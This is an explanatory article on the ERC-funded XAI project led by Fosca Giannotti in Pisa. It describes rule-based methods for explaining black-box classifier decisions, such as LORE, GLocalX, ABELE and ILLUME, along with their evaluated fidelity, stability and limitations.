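# Fosca Giannotti's ERC project XAI on explaining AI decisions

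## The grant, the group and the problem of opaque decisions

XAI, in full "Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making", was a research project on explaining the decisions of machine learning systems whose workings people cannot follow. The computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led it in Pisa from October 2019 to September 2025. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research that individual scientists propose, provided €2.5 million. The project shares its acronym with its field, explainable artificial intelligence.

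Giannotti's proposal starts with a story, reproduced in *Justifying AI decision making* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. A wealthy friend of Giannotti's asked his bank for a credit card for a vacation, and the bank offered him very little credit. The teller could not explain why. The friend asked the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his credit score. A long investigation traced the lower score to the bad credit of his house's former owner.

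The bank's system was a black box, a decision model whose internals the observer either doesn't know or cannot understand. The teller knew nothing about the model's internals. The executives presumably knew something about them, but finding the reason still took a long investigation. Systems like this learn from past records to give each applicant a score or a class. A model that assigns classes, such as grant or deny, is a classifier, and the project mostly set out to explain classifiers.

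In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least fifty points across three large US credit bureaus. They infer that the scoring systems either have undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. The bureaus may also have held different records on the same people, which the survey doesn't discuss. They also describe a London medical school that screened applicants with a program in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no data on ethnicity, but it still put ethnic minorities at a disadvantage through their surnames and places of birth.

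### The grant and its hosts

The ERC chose the project in its 2018 call for Advanced Grants, ERC-2018-ADG, and gave it the number 834756. D'Alessandro (2019) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, due italiani tra i ricercatori premiati dall'European Research Council* that 222 projects shared €540 million in that round. The average was about €2.4 million, so Giannotti's grant was of ordinary size for the scheme.

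*Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, a copy of EU open data published by Opendata, web and dolomites, lists the project's original terms. The project was to run for five years, from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024. Italy's National Research Council (CNR) coordinated it through ISTI, its computer science institute in Pisa, and had €1,265,750 of the grant. The University of Pisa had €1,022,000, and the Scuola Normale Superiore, a small elite university in the same city, had €212,250. The project ran a year longer than planned. ISTI-CNR's *XAI* gives its length as 72 months, and the last reporting period ended on 30 September 2025.

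The grant's host institution changed during the project. Giannotti became a professor at the Scuola Normale on 1 November 2021, taking the first chair of computer science in its history, according to Il Tirreno's *Prima cattedra in Informatica* (2021). The original data listed the host at CNR's headquarters in Rome, but CORDIS now places it in Pisa. The University of Pisa lists itself as a beneficiary of the grant, not its host, which leaves the Scuola Normale.

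### Giannotti and the Pisa group

Giannotti came to explanation from data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records. According to Scuola Normale Superiore's *Fosca Giannotti*, she graduated in computer science from Pisa in 1982, held positions at CNR and abroad (including in Los Angeles, Boston, Austin, Paris and Amsterdam), and became director of research at ISTI-CNR in 2007. She specialised in human movement data, social networks and privacy-protecting data mining. In an interview with Permisi (2021), in *Io, prima informatica con cattedra alla Normale*, she described her move to the Scuola Normale as a continuation of her research in Pisa.

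Most of the project's senior people belong to the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), a joint laboratory of CNR and the University of Pisa that the Scuola Normale later joined. According to KDD Lab's *Giannotti Fosca*, the laboratory dates from 1994 and was among the earliest in data mining. Dino Pedreschi, who heads the University of Pisa's part of the grant, worked with Giannotti in the 1990s on detecting tax fraud. In 2008 he, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini began research on finding discrimination in records of past decisions. They used if-then rules, and *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019) cites that experience in arguing that explanations should be expressed as rules.

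Riccardo Guidotti, born in 1988, is the youngest of the six and holds a degree and a doctorate from Pisa. He is the first author of the 2018 survey and of the first paper on LORE, the rule-based method at the project's core. Anna Monreale is the second author of both, and CORDIS also lists her on papers about merging explanations, about time series and about the privacy risks that explanations create. Ruggieri and Turini kept to logic and, with Laura State, built a tool that lets users query an explanation through logic programming.

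### Four problems under one name

The group's survey appeared in February 2018, a year and a half before the grant began. The group had found that researchers used the word "explanation" for quite different things, and it sorted the literature by the problem each method solves.

In their notation, a black box *b* takes a case *x*, such as a loan application with its income, savings and address, and returns a decision *b*(*x*). Many methods explain *b* by training a surrogate *c*, a simple model that imitates it. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a set of rules or a linear model, because researchers generally consider these readable. Accuracy measures how well a model's answers match the truth, while fidelity measures how well the surrogate's answers match the black box's, right or wrong. In the bank's case, a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the mistake about the house, because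 one that corrected it would be more accurate but useless as an explanation of the black box's decision.

Guidotti and colleagues define four problems.

- Model explanation asks for a surrogate that imitates the black box over all cases and that people can read as a whole. The bank's auditor could train a decision tree on thousands of past applications, labelled with the decisions the system gave, and look for a branch that tests the former owner's record. This is a global explanation.
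- Outcome explanation asks only for the reasons behind one decision. The surrogate needs to match the black box around the friend's application and nowhere else, and the result might be a single rule: if the former owner of the address had bad credit, then the limit is low. This is a local explanation, and it is what the friend was after.
- Inspection asks for a picture or text that shows how the black box behaves, with no surrogate to stand in for it. A chart of how the score moves as one input varies would tell the bank that the former owner's record has an influence. It would not tell the friend that this was his reason.
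- Transparent design drops the black box. The bank trains a readable model on its past records from the start, and the teller follows the path from the application to the decision.

The first three are post-hoc, meaning they add an explanation to a finished model from outside. A transparent model is interpretable by design, so no second model has to imitate it and the question of fidelity doesn't arise. According to the paper, interpretable methods sometimes sacrifice some accuracy.

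They also ask whether the person explaining the black box can query it at will and whether that person knows every feature it uses, but they set both questions aside for lack of literature. The story of the house illustrates the second question. Someone who varied the friend's income, savings and age and watched the score would never have found the reason, because the feature that mattered described somebody else. Even a model-agnostic method, which uses only the black box's inputs and outputs, requires the full list of inputs.

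In the work the survey covered, researchers mostly judged how understandable an explanation was by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule. None of them had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

### From local explanations to global ones

Four months later, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) set out what is recognisably the grant's plan in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. They wanted explanations that work for any black box, take the form of logic rules, cover both single cases and the whole model, and closely match the black box's behaviour. No existing method did all of this. Global sets of rules tended to be either too crude to match the black box or too long to read. Local methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, did not explain the whole model.

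They proposed explaining single cases first and building up to the whole model. In the local step, the method takes one case, runs many similar cases through the black box, and derives a rule from the outputs. It may also derive a counterfactual, which states what would have to change for the decision to be different. In the local-to-global step, it collects the rules for all available cases and repeatedly merges similar ones, trading simplicity against fidelity, until a short list describes the model. In the bank's case, the local step would give the friend the reason for his decision, and the merging would show whether the bank treats everyone who buys a debtor's house the same way.

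The 2018 paper has an example of merging, with invented credit rules:

- If the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance at most 300, then no credit.
- If the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance at most 200, then no credit.

The merged rule denies credit if, for some number *a* between 200 and 300, the credit balance is at most *a* and the checking balance is at most 500 − *a*. Setting *a* to 200 or 300 gives the original rules. But the merged rule also applies to a customer with 250 in each balance, whom neither original rule covers. Generalising adds claims about the black box that are not in any local explanation, so fidelity has to be measured again after each merge.

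The plan rests on three openly stated assumptions: logic is close to the way people reason, the line between "grant" and "deny" is simple near any one case even if it is complicated overall, and similar cases have similar explanations. The argument for the last two is that a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably memorised its training data and would do badly on new cases, so it isn't the kind of high-quality model anyone needs to explain.

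That is plausible for a table of bank customers, but less obviously so for images. The group's own survey describes accurate neural networks that change their answer, for example from tomato to dog, after an alteration too small for a person to see. Such results show that the boundary can be very close to an ordinary photograph, in directions nobody would think to check, though they don't prove that the boundary there is complicated.

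In these papers, "explanation by design" is easy to confuse with the narrower term "interpretable by design". In the plan, "explanation by design" means that whoever builds a model delivers an explanation with it, and the model may still be a deep neural network. A model that is interpretable by design is its own explanation. The plan's harder setting is explaining a black box that somebody else built, without access to its training data or internals.

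The grant turned the plan into five research activities, which the project's last periodic report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, lists:

- algorithms, both for local explanations and their generalisation to global ones and for models that are transparent by design;
- languages for explanations, meaning logic rules with a statistical or causal reading;
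- a "watchdog" platform where researchers share data sets and explanation algorithms and compare methods;
- case studies that involve the people who would use the explanations, with health and fraud detection as the proposal's priorities;
- law and ethics, including how explanations serve the rights in EU data protection law.

The causal reading was the more ambitious part of the language work. A rule's basic statistic is its confidence, the share of cases meeting its conditions that received the decision. High confidence shows that the conditions and the decision occur together, but not that the conditions determined the decision. The difference matters to someone who wants to contest a refusal or get a better answer next time.

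### The second survey

During the grant, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) extended the 2018 survey in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*. They reorganised explanation methods by type of data, so that users can find which explanations are available for theirs. For a table of loan applications, the options include a weight for each feature, a rule, typical examples of a class, and a counterfactual. For an image, the weights become a map of the pixels that mattered, and for a text they become highlighted words. The survey covers time series and graphs more briefly.

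The larger addition was measurement. The 2018 survey had classified methods without running them, but Bodria and colleagues tested a selection of widely used ones for fidelity, stability, robustness and running time. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. They define it by the ratio L = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, where e(x) is the explanation of case x and x′ ranges over the cases near it. If two applicants differ by €10 in savings and receive unrelated reasons, L is large and neither should put much trust in the reason. Their example of a fidelity measure is weaker because it compares the surrogate with the black box on the same cases that were used to train the surrogate, which is an easy test. They also favoured methods with working code, so the comparison represents tools people could run better than it represents the whole literature. They set up a website to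 add new methods as they appear.

### What was new, and how much came out

By the start of the grant in October 2019, the taxonomy, the first version of LORE and the local-to-global plan were all in print. The 2019 version of the plan shares whole phrases with the proposal and acknowledges support from a different EU project, SoBigData. The ERC grant therefore extended a programme already under way. The project's last periodic report calls the taxonomy a preliminary result of the XAI team and credits the 2018 survey with more than 7,000 citations, but the survey predates the funding.

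The same report lists about 150 publications, 72 of them open access, along with 14 doctoral theses on explainable AI, 26 workshops, three conferences and seven tutorials. The publication count only loosely measures work on explanation, since the CORDIS list includes papers on traffic routing and urban emissions, production networks in Dutch industry, and measuring peace through world news. Most of the titles do concern explanation, though, and many of those papers build on LORE.

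## How LORE explains a single decision

LORE ("local rule-based explanations") explains a single decision of a black box by returning a factual rule, which gives the conditions behind the decision, and counterfactual rules, which give the smallest changes that would reverse it. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced the method in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) for tabular data and decisions with two possible outcomes.

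LORE is model-agnostic and doesn't need the black box's training data. It requires the possible values of each feature, roughly how common they are, and unlimited queries to the black box. Guidotti and colleagues argue that unlimited queries would be possible in a court case or when a company tests its own product. A customer at a bank counter wouldn't have that access. At the default settings, one explanation takes about 10,000 queries, because LORE scores two populations of 500 artificial cases over ten generations.

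### Generating the neighbours

The obvious way to explore the black box around a case is to scatter random cases near it. But if the applicant is far from the line between "grant" and "deny", nearly all of those cases get the same decision, and a surrogate trained on them learns little about what would change it. LORE instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding and selection:

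1. Fill the population with copies of the case *x*.
2. Score every case and select the best.
3. Pair up some of the cases and swap the values of two features between them.
4. In some cases, replace values with random ones, drawn according to how common each value is.
5. Repeat for ten generations.

LORE runs this search twice, once for neighbours that get the same decision as *x* and once for neighbours that get the other decision. The two runs maximise different fitness functions:

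fitness₌(*z*) = I(*b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*)) + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − I(*z* = *x*)

fitness≠(*z*) = I(*b*(*z*) ≠ *b*(*x*)) + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − I(*z* = *x*)

Here *b* is the black box, *z* is a candidate neighbour, and I(…) is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term rewards the right decision, the second rewards closeness to *x*, and the third penalises plain copies. The distance *d* combines two kinds of features:

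*d*(*x*, *z*) = (*h*/*m*) · SM(*x*, *z*) + ((*m* − *h*)/*m*) · NE(*x*, *z*)

*h* of the *m* features are categorical, such as sex. SM is the share of categorical features on which the two cases differ, and NE is a normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical features.

Suppose a bank denied a loan to a man of 22 with an income of 800 and no car. Two of his four features, sex and car, are categorical. One candidate neighbour is a man of 24 with an income of 950 and no car, to whom the black box grants the loan. If NE is 0.1, his distance from the applicant is 2/4 · 0 + 2/4 · 0.1 = 0.05, and his fitness≠ is 1 + 0.95 − 0 = 1.95. A woman who gets the loan but otherwise matches the applicant differs on one of the two categorical features, so her distance is 2/4 · 0.5 = 0.25 and her fitness≠ is 1.75. The slightly older and richer man therefore ranks higher in the search. A copy of the applicant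 scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

The right decision is worth a full point, so even a very close neighbour with the wrong decision can never outscore one with the right decision. Together, the two runs produce about as many grants as denials, most of them near the boundary. LORE labels each case with the black box's decision and trains a decision tree on the labelled cases.

### Reading the rules off the tree

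The loan applicant is an example from *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2022), which uses an invented tree to explain his case. His path from the root to a leaf gives the factual rule: if age is at most 25, sex is male and income is at most 900, then deny. The car isn't in the rule because the tree doesn't test for it on that path.

For the counterfactual rules, LORE collects every path that ends in the other decision and counts the conditions on it that the applicant fails.

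| Path to "grant" | What he would have to change | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| age at most 25, male, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| age between 17 and 25, female | sex | 1 |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | age and car | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | age and income | 2 |

LORE keeps only the paths with the fewest changes, here the first two. The 2022 version also accepts constraints on what can change. If sex is fixed as male, the second path is ruled out and the advice is to earn more than 900. LORE can also build a concrete counterfactual case from a rule by moving each failing value just past its limit. In this example, the case is the same man with an income barely above 900.

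The path that drops out is useless to the applicant, but an auditor would want to see it because it shows that a woman with the same age, income and lack of a car gets the loan. The group's main example comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In the 2018 paper, the factual rule assigns high risk to an African-American of at most 39 with a record of reoffending. One counterfactual changes the age to over 40, and another changes the race to Native American. The later papers keep the rule but make the counterfactual person white, so the example is safer to read as an illustration than as a finding about COMPAS. The black boxes in the tests were also classifiers that the researchers trained on published COMPAS data, not COMPAS itself.

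A judge could use the race counterfactual to detect bias, but the defendant can't act on it. The right constraints therefore depend on who will read the explanation, and LORE lets the user set them. The 2022 paper also describes a 20-year-old African-American man whom a neural network rated as high risk. With his age, race and sex fixed, the remaining advice was to have fewer prior arrests or more days between arrest and screening, which he can't change either. The constraint language allows a rule that a number must not go down, but the researchers didn't apply one to his prior arrests.

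### The 2018 tests

Guidotti and colleagues first tested LORE on three public data sets: adult (48,842 people, labelled by whether their income was above or below $50,000), COMPAS (over 10,000 defendants, labelled high risk or not) and German credit (1,000 borrowers, labelled good or bad). They trained a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network on 80% of each data set, then used LORE to explain the models' decisions on the rest.

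Fidelity averaged 0.993 on the same neighbours used to train the tree, which is an easy test. The tree agreed with the black box on the explained case itself 96.2% of the time, which is a more informative measure. In the other 3.8% of cases, the factual rule gave reasons for a decision the person hadn't received.

The group also trained a single tree on all the test cases. On German credit its fidelity was only 0.571, against 0.988 for LORE's local trees. On COMPAS it reached 0.935 but was 12 levels deep, while the local trees averaged fewer than five. This supports the group's assumption that the decision boundary is simpler near one case than overall.

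The main competitor was LIME, whose local model is linear, trained on random neighbours, and gives a weight for each feature. Across the nine combinations of data set and black box, LIME matched the black box's decision on the explained case more often in three:

- the neural network on German credit (1.00 against 0.980);
- the neural network on adult (0.998 against 0.918);
- the support vector machine on adult (0.987 against 0.985).

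LORE led in the other six, by up to 11.5 percentage points. The comparison was fairly favorable to LIME, because the researchers tried it with explanations of two to ten features and kept its best score.

Anchor, a successor to LIME, also produces rules. It adds conditions until it estimates that the rule is right at least 95% of the time. The researchers ran LORE and Anchor ten times on the same case and measured how much the rules' features overlapped. LORE was more stable in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly. It scored 0.70 against Anchor's 0.69 for the random forest on the adult dataset, but 0.82 against 0.32 for the support vector machine on German credit. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the 2019 journal version by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, concludes that Anchor's rules are more precise than LORE's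 but less general and less stable.

The 2018 paper shows the LORE, Anchor and LIME explanations for one German credit applicant. LORE's rule uses the amount of credit, home ownership, the absence of other debtors and the credit history. Anchor's rule uses the credit history and the loan's duration. LIME gives its largest weight to duration, which isn't in LORE's rule. Credit history is the only feature in all three explanations.

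### When the advice fails

LORE's weakest result concerns the counterfactual cases. The tree assigns each of them the new decision by construction, but the black box gave the same decision at a mean rate of only 0.588. The other four ways of building a neighbourhood that the researchers compared scored lower, between 0.349 and 0.501.

Following the advice exactly therefore fails about four times in ten. The young man might take a second job to bring his income to 901 and be refused again.

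This is compatible with a fidelity of 0.993. The tree's limit of 900 is an estimate. If the black box's real limit for this man is 940, the tree misclassifies only cases between 900 and 940, and there may be few neighbours in that range. But the smallest possible change puts the advised case there. The 2018 figures fit this explanation, since agreement was higher, at 0.756, across all the neighbours that satisfied the counterfactual rules. An applicant would probably do better to clear the limit by a margin, but LORE doesn't show how large it needs to be.

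The journal version reports better rates, 0.78 on German credit and 0.87 on COMPAS. It omits the adult dataset from that comparison, and its settings differ somewhat, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is a real improvement.

### The repairs in LORE_sa

LORE_sa, where "sa" means "stable and actionable", is the 2022 version. It changes the method in four ways.

- It generates five neighbourhoods of 1,000 cases, trains a tree on each and merges the five trees into one. A single tree can change a lot when its training data changes a little, and combining several evens this out. The merged tree still has paths, so rules can come from it as before.
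- If the merged tree disagrees with the black box about the explained case, LORE_sa starts again. This happened in 0.4% of cases.
- It filters counterfactual rules through the user's constraints.
- It runs each constructed counterfactual case through the black box and withholds the case if the decision doesn't change.

The fitness functions also changed to use the black box's probabilities when it provides them, so the search can distinguish a borderline refusal from a clear one.

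The last repair addresses the 0.588 directly, but only partly. LORE_sa withholds a case that fails the check but still shows the rule behind it, so someone who reads "income above 900" may still be getting advice that wouldn't change the black box's decision. The 2022 evaluation doesn't include the check's failure rate.

*Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* compares LORE_sa with other methods on ten tabular data sets and four kinds of black box. Two of these methods are new here: SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features, and MAPLE, which fits local linear models using random forests. Lower is better in every column except fidelity.

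| Method | Fidelity | Conditions or features per explanation | Instability between similar cases | Instability between repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LORE_sa | 0.992 | 4.0 | 0.073 | 0.107 |
| LORE | 0.996 | 4.9 | 0.123 | 0.259 |
| Anchor | 0.912 | 5.0 | 0.174 | 0.651 |
| LIME | 0.904 | 9.7 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| SHAP | not applicable | 6.1 | 0.608 | 0.017 |
| MAPLE | 0.949 | 29.0 | 0.651 | none (deterministic) |

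In the paper's figures, SHAP and MAPLE were more stable than LORE_sa over repeated runs on the same case, but LORE_sa was the most stable across similar cases. The paper's statement that SHAP and MAPLE were more stable therefore holds only for repeated runs. SHAP was stable partly because the researchers gave it a single reference case to compare against, and other reference cases could have led to different explanations.

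The factual rules became more general, covering 74% of the neighbourhood, up from 49% for LORE. Their precision, the share of covered neighbours that got the stated decision, fell from 0.993 to 0.772. The 0.772 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A rule that covers 74% of the neighbours and is wrong about 23% of those would be wrong about roughly 17% of the neighbourhood, yet the tree that contains it is wrong about less than 1%. Averages over many cases don't have to match this calculation, but in the appendix LORE_sa's precision is also between 0.96 and 1.00 on adult, COMPAS and German credit. I would hesitate to conclude from the 0.772 alone that merging ruins the rules.

 

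To test whether explanations identify the right features, the researchers built 1,400 artificial data sets and used them to train classifiers whose decision logic they knew. LORE_sa identified the right features more accurately than its competitors when the data had at most 16 features. With more features, it matched LIME and SHAP on rule-based classifiers and was slightly less accurate than both on linear ones.

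Constraints also have drawbacks. On the adult dataset, holding features such as age, race and sex constant cut the average number of counterfactual rules from 2.9 to 1.8 and raised the average number of changes each rule required from 1.3 to 2.2.

LORE's largest drawback is that it is slow, taking about 316 seconds per explanation on average. For support vector machines it took 8 seconds on COMPAS and German credit and 62 on adult, where SHAP took under a second and LIME about three. The genetic search accounts for over 90% of the running time and, at the default settings, makes roughly 100,000 queries per explanation. The ten searches are independent, so they could run in parallel. The current software, version 1.1.3 of June 2026, offers random neighbours as a faster option, but this lowers fidelity and may miss important patterns, according to its page on the Python package index, PyPI's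 *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*.

### Comparisons from 2025

Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, ran a test similar to the one that produced the 0.588. They applied the changes in LORE's rules to real cases and checked whether the black box switched to the decision the rule predicted. Across five data sets and two black boxes, it switched 61.3% of the time, with rates from 37% on data about telephone customers to 77% on data from a paper-machinery factory. Their own method, RaMiCo, reached 73.7%, and a simple surrogate tree reached 70.15%.

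The paper describes LORE as the version with merged trees, so the repairs don't seem to have made the rules themselves much more dependable. The test wasn't independent, because Guidotti is a co-author and the paper acknowledges the ERC grant. That makes LORE's poor result easier to believe, although anyone presenting a new method also has a reason to show it outperforming others.

In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), LORE scored between 0.04 and 0.22 for robustness on six data sets, while the best method on each scored between 0.54 and 0.96. For faithfulness, LORE scored between 0.50 and 0.76 and beat Anchor on three of the six. The robustness scores are on a different scale from the 2022 instability figures, but they cast doubt on how far LORE_sa's lead in stability carries over to other tests.

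### Correlation, and Rudin's objection

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that model-agnostic counterfactual methods have no basis in a theory of causes and so present correlations as if they were reasons. This criticism partly applies to LORE. LORE does test the black box by changing its inputs and observing the outputs, but it draws each feature's values independently, so a neighbour may combine an age and an education level that rarely go together. The advice "income above 900" also depends on length of employment staying constant, but a real applicant who raises his income by changing jobs changes both.

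In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. LORE's failed counterfactuals are errors of this kind, and they can harm people who rely on them.

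Guidotti and colleagues reply that interpretable design is very promising but still in its infancy, while opaque systems are already in use and need explaining now. The second point is stronger, because a defendant or an outside auditor can't replace the model that produced a score. The claim that interpretable design is in its infancy is harder to defend for tabular data, since the tree-building method LORE_sa uses dates from 1984.

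The reply also doesn't help a bank choose a new model, but the accuracy figures that Gagliardi and colleagues report do. A plain decision tree was more accurate than both black boxes on the telephone customers (78% against 74% and 77%) and fell between them on the adult data set. On the other three data sets it was four to six points behind. Whether the extra accuracy justifies an opaque model depends on the decision, and a tree is a real alternative only if it's small enough to read.

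## Other methods from the project and the tests with clinicians

LORE explains one decision about one row of a table. Most of the project's other methods reuse its parts (artificial neighbours, a small decision tree, factual and counterfactual rules) to explain whole models or decisions about images, time series and patient records. ILLUME, the latest method, doesn't use artificial neighbours.

### GLocalX: from many rules to a few

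*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) carries out the local-to-global step of the 2018 plan. It starts with one LORE rule per case, between 209 and 6,837 rules depending on the data set, and merges them pair by pair.

The method merges the most similar pair first. Similarity is the number of cases that both rules cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. If two rules together cover 100 cases and share 80 of them, their similarity is 0.8, even if they use different features. The merge then depends on whether the rules agree.

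- If they give the same decision, GLocalX joins them. It widens the ranges to include both rules and drops any feature that only one of them mentions. "Office clerks of at least 50: deny" and "anyone of at least 40: deny" become "anyone of at least 40: deny".
- If they cover the same case but give different decisions, GLocalX keeps the rule with the higher fidelity whole and cuts the overlapping ranges out of the other.

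GLocalX keeps a merge only if it does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise it tries the next pair, and it stops when no pair passes this test. A final filter keeps the rules with the highest fidelity. If two of these rules give different predictions for a case, GLocalX uses the more accurate one.

The cut can remove too much. In the paper's example, one rule accepts managers who are at least 20 and ask for more than 8,000. Another denies unemployed people who are at least 25 and ask for 10,000 or more. Trimming the first rule against the second leaves only managers between 20 and 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. A manager of 40 who asks for 20,000 then falls under neither rule, although the denial rule never applied to managers.

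For a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 rules to six. These six agreed with the forest on 87% of the test cases, compared with 66% for the 1,515 unmerged rules. A decision tree limited to four levels agreed on 89% but had 30 rules.

The short list is less clear than it looks. Three of the six rules printed in the paper only add conditions to a broader rule in the same list. The labels also seem to be swapped, since one rule classes men under 45 with at least four earlier offences as people who won't reoffend.

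GLocalX's main limit is that its rules may not cover every case. Cases left uncovered get the majority decision, without an explanation. The published version also handles only two classes. Müller and co-authors (2025) have since built CFIRE, which also turns local explanations into global rules and is designed to cover every class in problems with two or more.

### ABELE and LASTS: neighbours for images and time series

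LORE can make a neighbour by changing someone's age, but changing a photograph's pixels at random mostly produces noise, and a black box's outputs for noise reveal little about how it handles photographs. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE, which avoids this problem by using an autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. For handwritten digits, ABELE compresses each image's 784 pixels into four numbers. A small change to these numbers usually gives another plausible digit. ABELE uses a third network, the discriminator, to reject combinations of numbers unlike those that real images produce.

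1. The encoder compresses the image.
2. LORE's genetic search generates similar sets of numbers, and the discriminator discards the implausible ones.
3. The decoder turns the rest into images, and the black box labels them.
4. ABELE trains a decision tree on the numbers and labels, and reads the factual and counterfactual rules off it.
5. It generates new sets of numbers that satisfy the rules and decodes them into images.

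The user sees images instead of the rules, which would mean nothing to them because the four numbers have no names. Exemplars are artificial images with the same label as the original, and counter-exemplars have a different label. A map also marks the parts of the original image that can vary without changing the label. For one handwritten nine, the counter-exemplars included a four with a gap at the top of the loop.

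Guidotti and colleagues measured how much the maps changed when they added noise to an image. On digits classified by a neural network, ABELE scored 0.380 and LIME 1.485 (lower is better). The simplest of the other methods, which maps how strongly each pixel affects the output, scored 0.393 on digits and beat ABELE on clothing and colour photographs.

ABELE needs a set of similar images to train its autoencoder, while LORE needs no such set for tables. ABELE's explanations can only be as good as the images its decoder produces. On small colour photographs, the reconstruction error rose from 20 on the training images to 45 on new ones. The paper shows no explanations for those photographs, and none of its explanations were tested on people.

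*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) applied ABELE to medical images. Giannotti's lecture slides *The social dimensions of human-centered AI* (2023) include an example. The classifier labels a lesion as a common mole with 99.1% confidence, and the explanation shows artificial images of moles beside a counter-exemplar that the classifier labels as a skin cancer.

LASTS applies the same idea to time series, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat. Guidotti, Monreale and Spinnato describe the method in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier*. LASTS finds exemplars and counter-exemplars in the compressed space, decodes them, and trains a second tree on the decoded series. This tree tests for shapelets, short stretches with a characteristic shape, so the explanation can state which shapes a trace must and must not contain to get its label. Spinnato, Guidotti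 and colleagues present a later version in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* that also handles series with several simultaneous signals. In the 2020 experiments, the explanations were faithful to the classifier, but this does not show that they help people make decisions. *An explanation that lasts*, in ERCIM News, still listed tests with human decision-makers as future work.

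### DoctorXAI: plausible patients

DoctorXAI, which Cecilia Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Pedreschi presented in 2020, explains black boxes that predict a patient's future diagnoses from the sequence of past visits and the diagnoses made at each. Random changes to a patient's record could produce a medically implausible history, so DoctorXAI uses a medical ontology, a structured map of conditions and how they relate, to create plausible histories similar to the real one. Giannotti describes the method as LORE with an ontology added.

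The method lists the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction and the absent diagnoses that would have changed it. It works only where records use standard codes and an ontology links them. Its main test with users is the clinician study described below.

### ILLUME: one model, many explanations

ILLUME replaces LORE's slow search around every case with one surrogate for all cases, and still draws a different explanation from it for each.

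According to CORDIS, the idea began in Francesco Bodria's doctoral thesis as a method called Interpretable Latent Space. The method replaces the original features with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, and learns the weights from cases that the black box has labelled. Anyone can read from the weights how much income, for example, adds to each new feature. But the weights are the same for everyone, which is too rigid for a complicated black box.

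ILLUME gives each case its own weights. In *Explanations Go Linear*, a neural network takes a case *x* and returns a table of weights *W*(*x*), which define the new features:

*z*ᵣ = Σⱼ *W*ⱼᵣ(*x*) · *x*ⱼ

The index *j* runs over the original features and *r* over the new ones. The encoding is linear for any one applicant but nonlinear overall, because the weights differ between applicants.

To learn these weights, ILLUME calculates how likely one case in every pair is to count as the other's neighbour, first by their original features and then by the black box's answers. It adjusts the weights so that the new features give similar neighbours. Further terms in the training objective push similar cases towards similar weights and penalise weights that jump after a tiny change in the case. The black box's answer guides the training but is never an input to the network, so the surrogate can't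 just copy it.

ILLUME then trains a readable surrogate on the new features. If this is a logistic regression with global weights βᵣ, the local weight of original feature *j* is

ψⱼ(*x*) = Σᵣ βᵣ · *W*ⱼᵣ(*x*)

In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to Alice, who is 25. Suppose β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. For Alice, the first new feature gives age a weight of −0.3 and income 0.4, and the second gives age 0.4 and education 0.5. Income's local weight is then 2 · 0.4 = 0.8, education's is 1 · 0.5 = 0.5, and age's is 2 · (−0.3) + 1 · 0.4 = −0.2. For another applicant, the two global weights would be the same, but the table would be different, and so would the explanation.

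The surrogate can also be a decision tree, which gives rules. ILLUME converts the tree's limits on the new features into limits on the original ones by calculating how far each original feature could change before the person took a different path through the tree. For example, Bob, who is 18 and earns 25,000, gets a rule with limits of 20 for age and 30,000 for income. ILLUME calculates each limit with the other features unchanged. If age and income both contribute to the same new feature, Bob could reach both limits at once and cross the tree's boundary while still satisfying the rule.

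Across 18 real data sets, ILLUME's rules averaged 0.505 for robustness, against 0.225 for LORE. But a single linear encoding shared by all cases scored higher, at 0.672, and was only slightly less faithful to the black box (0.626 against 0.658). The individual encodings are therefore of doubtful benefit for rules. They are much more clearly useful for feature weights, where they raised robustness from 0.494 to 0.959 and faithfulness from 0.496 to 0.656.

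Speed is the clearest gain. After one training run, an explanation took about 4.5 milliseconds on data with 16 features, while LIME took 8.3 seconds on data with only eight.

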